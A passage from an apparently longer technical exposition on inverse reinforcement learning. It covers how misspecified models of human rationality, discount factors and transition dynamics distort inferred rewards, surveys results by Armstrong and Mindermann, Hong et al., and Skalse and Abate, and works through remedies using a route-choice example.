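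A similar argument applies to reversed preferences. If an expert pursues reward R with planner p, reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same behaviour and takes only a few extra instructions to describe. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish an expert who pursues a goal imperfectly from one who wants the opposite and fails systematically.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity does not clearly favour the explanation people would consider reasonable. They also conjecture that this explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it must specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

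Later researchers have looked for extra assumptions that would make the problem solvable. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tried to learn the biases from data. According to Skalse and Abate's *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its method learned the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions" about what counts as a plausible reward or approximately rational behaviour. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that they already share some of these assumptions.

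### How much error reward inference tolerates

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a negative and a positive result about inferring an expert's reward when the learner assumes the wrong rule for how the expert chooses actions. The negative result is that when actions vary continuously, the inferred reward can have a squared error of more than half the largest possible, even if the true rule is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state. The proof constructs an expert whose action probabilities differ from those the learner assumes only at the exact actions in the sample, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

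The positive result assumes strong log-concavity, which rules out such experts. Roughly, this means that the log-probability of each action must curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the relative entropy between the true and assumed rules, averaged over the states the expert visits.

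For a choice between two routes whose rewards differ by at most 2, c is about 0.105. With a relative entropy of 0.01, the error in the reward difference can then be as large as about 0.44. If the rewards may differ by as much as 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the error can reach about 1.7. The guarantee is therefore weakest for experts who choose most reliably.

Hong and colleagues also ran experiments in grid worlds and in the video game Lunar Lander. Small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the reward, either with simulated biases or with one derived from human demonstrations.

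In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors still let a learner with unlimited data always find a good enough reward. They consider two standards for "good enough", which require the learned reward either to make the same policies optimal as the true reward or to rank all policies in the same order.

| Rule the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
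|---|---|---|
| The expert is always optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any other rule that makes the best actions the most likely and gives every action some probability | Wrong amount of randomness only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Wrong amount of randomness only |

Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value, and that value is calculated as if all later choices will be optimal. Maximum causal entropy instead allows for randomness in the later choices when calculating the value.

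A learner that infers the reward can tolerate a wrong assumption about how random the expert is. If the expert is three times as reliable as expected, the learner can multiply the reward by three. In the example of the three routes, the learner already knew the reward, so it could only conclude that the expert was obeying a rule. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this rescaling to show that its learned rewards lead to performance in new environments about as good as the expert's would be. It assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, and it does not cover perfectly deterministic experts.

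None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a worker with a discount factor of 0.98 does not care which aisle they use, but the learner assumes 0.99. The learner may then infer a reward of −990 for entering the north aisle and 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These rewards cancel with a discount factor of 0.99 but add up to −10 with the worker's 0.98, so an agent that maximised this reward using the worker's discount factor would avoid the north aisle.

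Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure how large such errors can be. Their distance between rewards runs from 0, when two rewards rank all policies identically, to 1. An arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can still allow a distance of about 0.5, at which the rewards are nearly unrelated.

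They also prove that, for any rule under which the policy varies continuously with the reward, a tiny change in the observed policy can allow almost any error in the inferred reward. Suppose one worker uses the left door on 50.1 per cent of trips and another uses it on 49.9 per cent. The first prefers the left door and the second prefers the right. The measure of distance between rewards ignores the strength of a preference, so it places their rewards far apart, even though either worker would lose very little by using the door they like less.

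Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to error, while Hong and colleagues are more optimistic. They differ mainly because Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward. Their discount result relies on rewards like −990 and 1,000, which are large but almost cancel, and they acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards might exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that a single reward fits the data best, and for leaving it unclear when strong log-concavity holds.

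### Remedies and their assumptions

The simplest way to correct the false prohibition on the third route is to estimate the worker's reliability. Let β be the number that multiplies the reward. The learner assumed β = 1, but the true value was 3. The 30 trips give no information about β if the third route is forbidden, because the other two have equal rewards. The learner needs to see the worker choose between permitted routes with different known rewards. Between routes worth −4 and −5, a worker with β = 1 takes the better one 73 per cent of the time, and a worker with β = 3 takes it 95 per cent of the time. If the worker takes the better route on 19 of 20 such trips, the evidence favours β = 3 over β = 1 by about 27 to 1.

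Even without these extra trips, a learner would avoid most of the error by treating β as uncertain. If it gave β = 1 and β = 3 equal prior probabilities, the odds in favour of the prohibition would fall from 158 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Both approaches assume that β is the same in every situation and that the exponential rule is right apart from the value of β.

A heavier-tailed rule gives poor options more probability than the exponential rule does, so an occasional blunder has only a limited effect on the inferred reward. Under the exponential rule with β = 1, a worker with two routes worth −4 would take a third worth −14 about once in 44,000 trips, so a single such trip would be strong evidence that the assumed rewards were wrong. Under a heavier-tailed rule that has the worker choose a route at random on 5 per cent of trips, the worker would take the third route about once in 60 trips.

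The same change can create false prohibitions. Suppose the third route is worth −8 and the worker never takes it in 200 trips. Under the exponential rule, this favours a prohibition by about 6 to 1. If the learner also expects random choices on 5 per cent of trips, the odds rise to about 168 to 1, because it would expect the worker to have taken the route by mistake if it were allowed. A heavier-tailed rule therefore relies on the expert making such mistakes at roughly the assumed rate.

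A learner with labelled examples does not have to interpret what is missing from the data. One reliable statement that a trip is permitted refutes a false prohibition, just as one negative example refutes an overgeneral hypothesis. Horning noted that his procedure could use negative examples directly. He also considered a learner that chooses which strings to ask about. The best strategy is probably to ask the question expected to provide the most information, but he found no effective way to calculate how much information to expect.

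Labels require assumptions too. The person who gives them must be judging what is permitted, not what is sensible, and the learner must know how often the labels are wrong. If a supervisor who is right 95 per cent of the time says that the third route is permitted, the odds shift towards permission by a factor of 19. A learner that started at 158 to 1 in favour of the prohibition would still favour it by about 8 to 1, while a learner with the correct value of β would favour permission by about 9 to 1.
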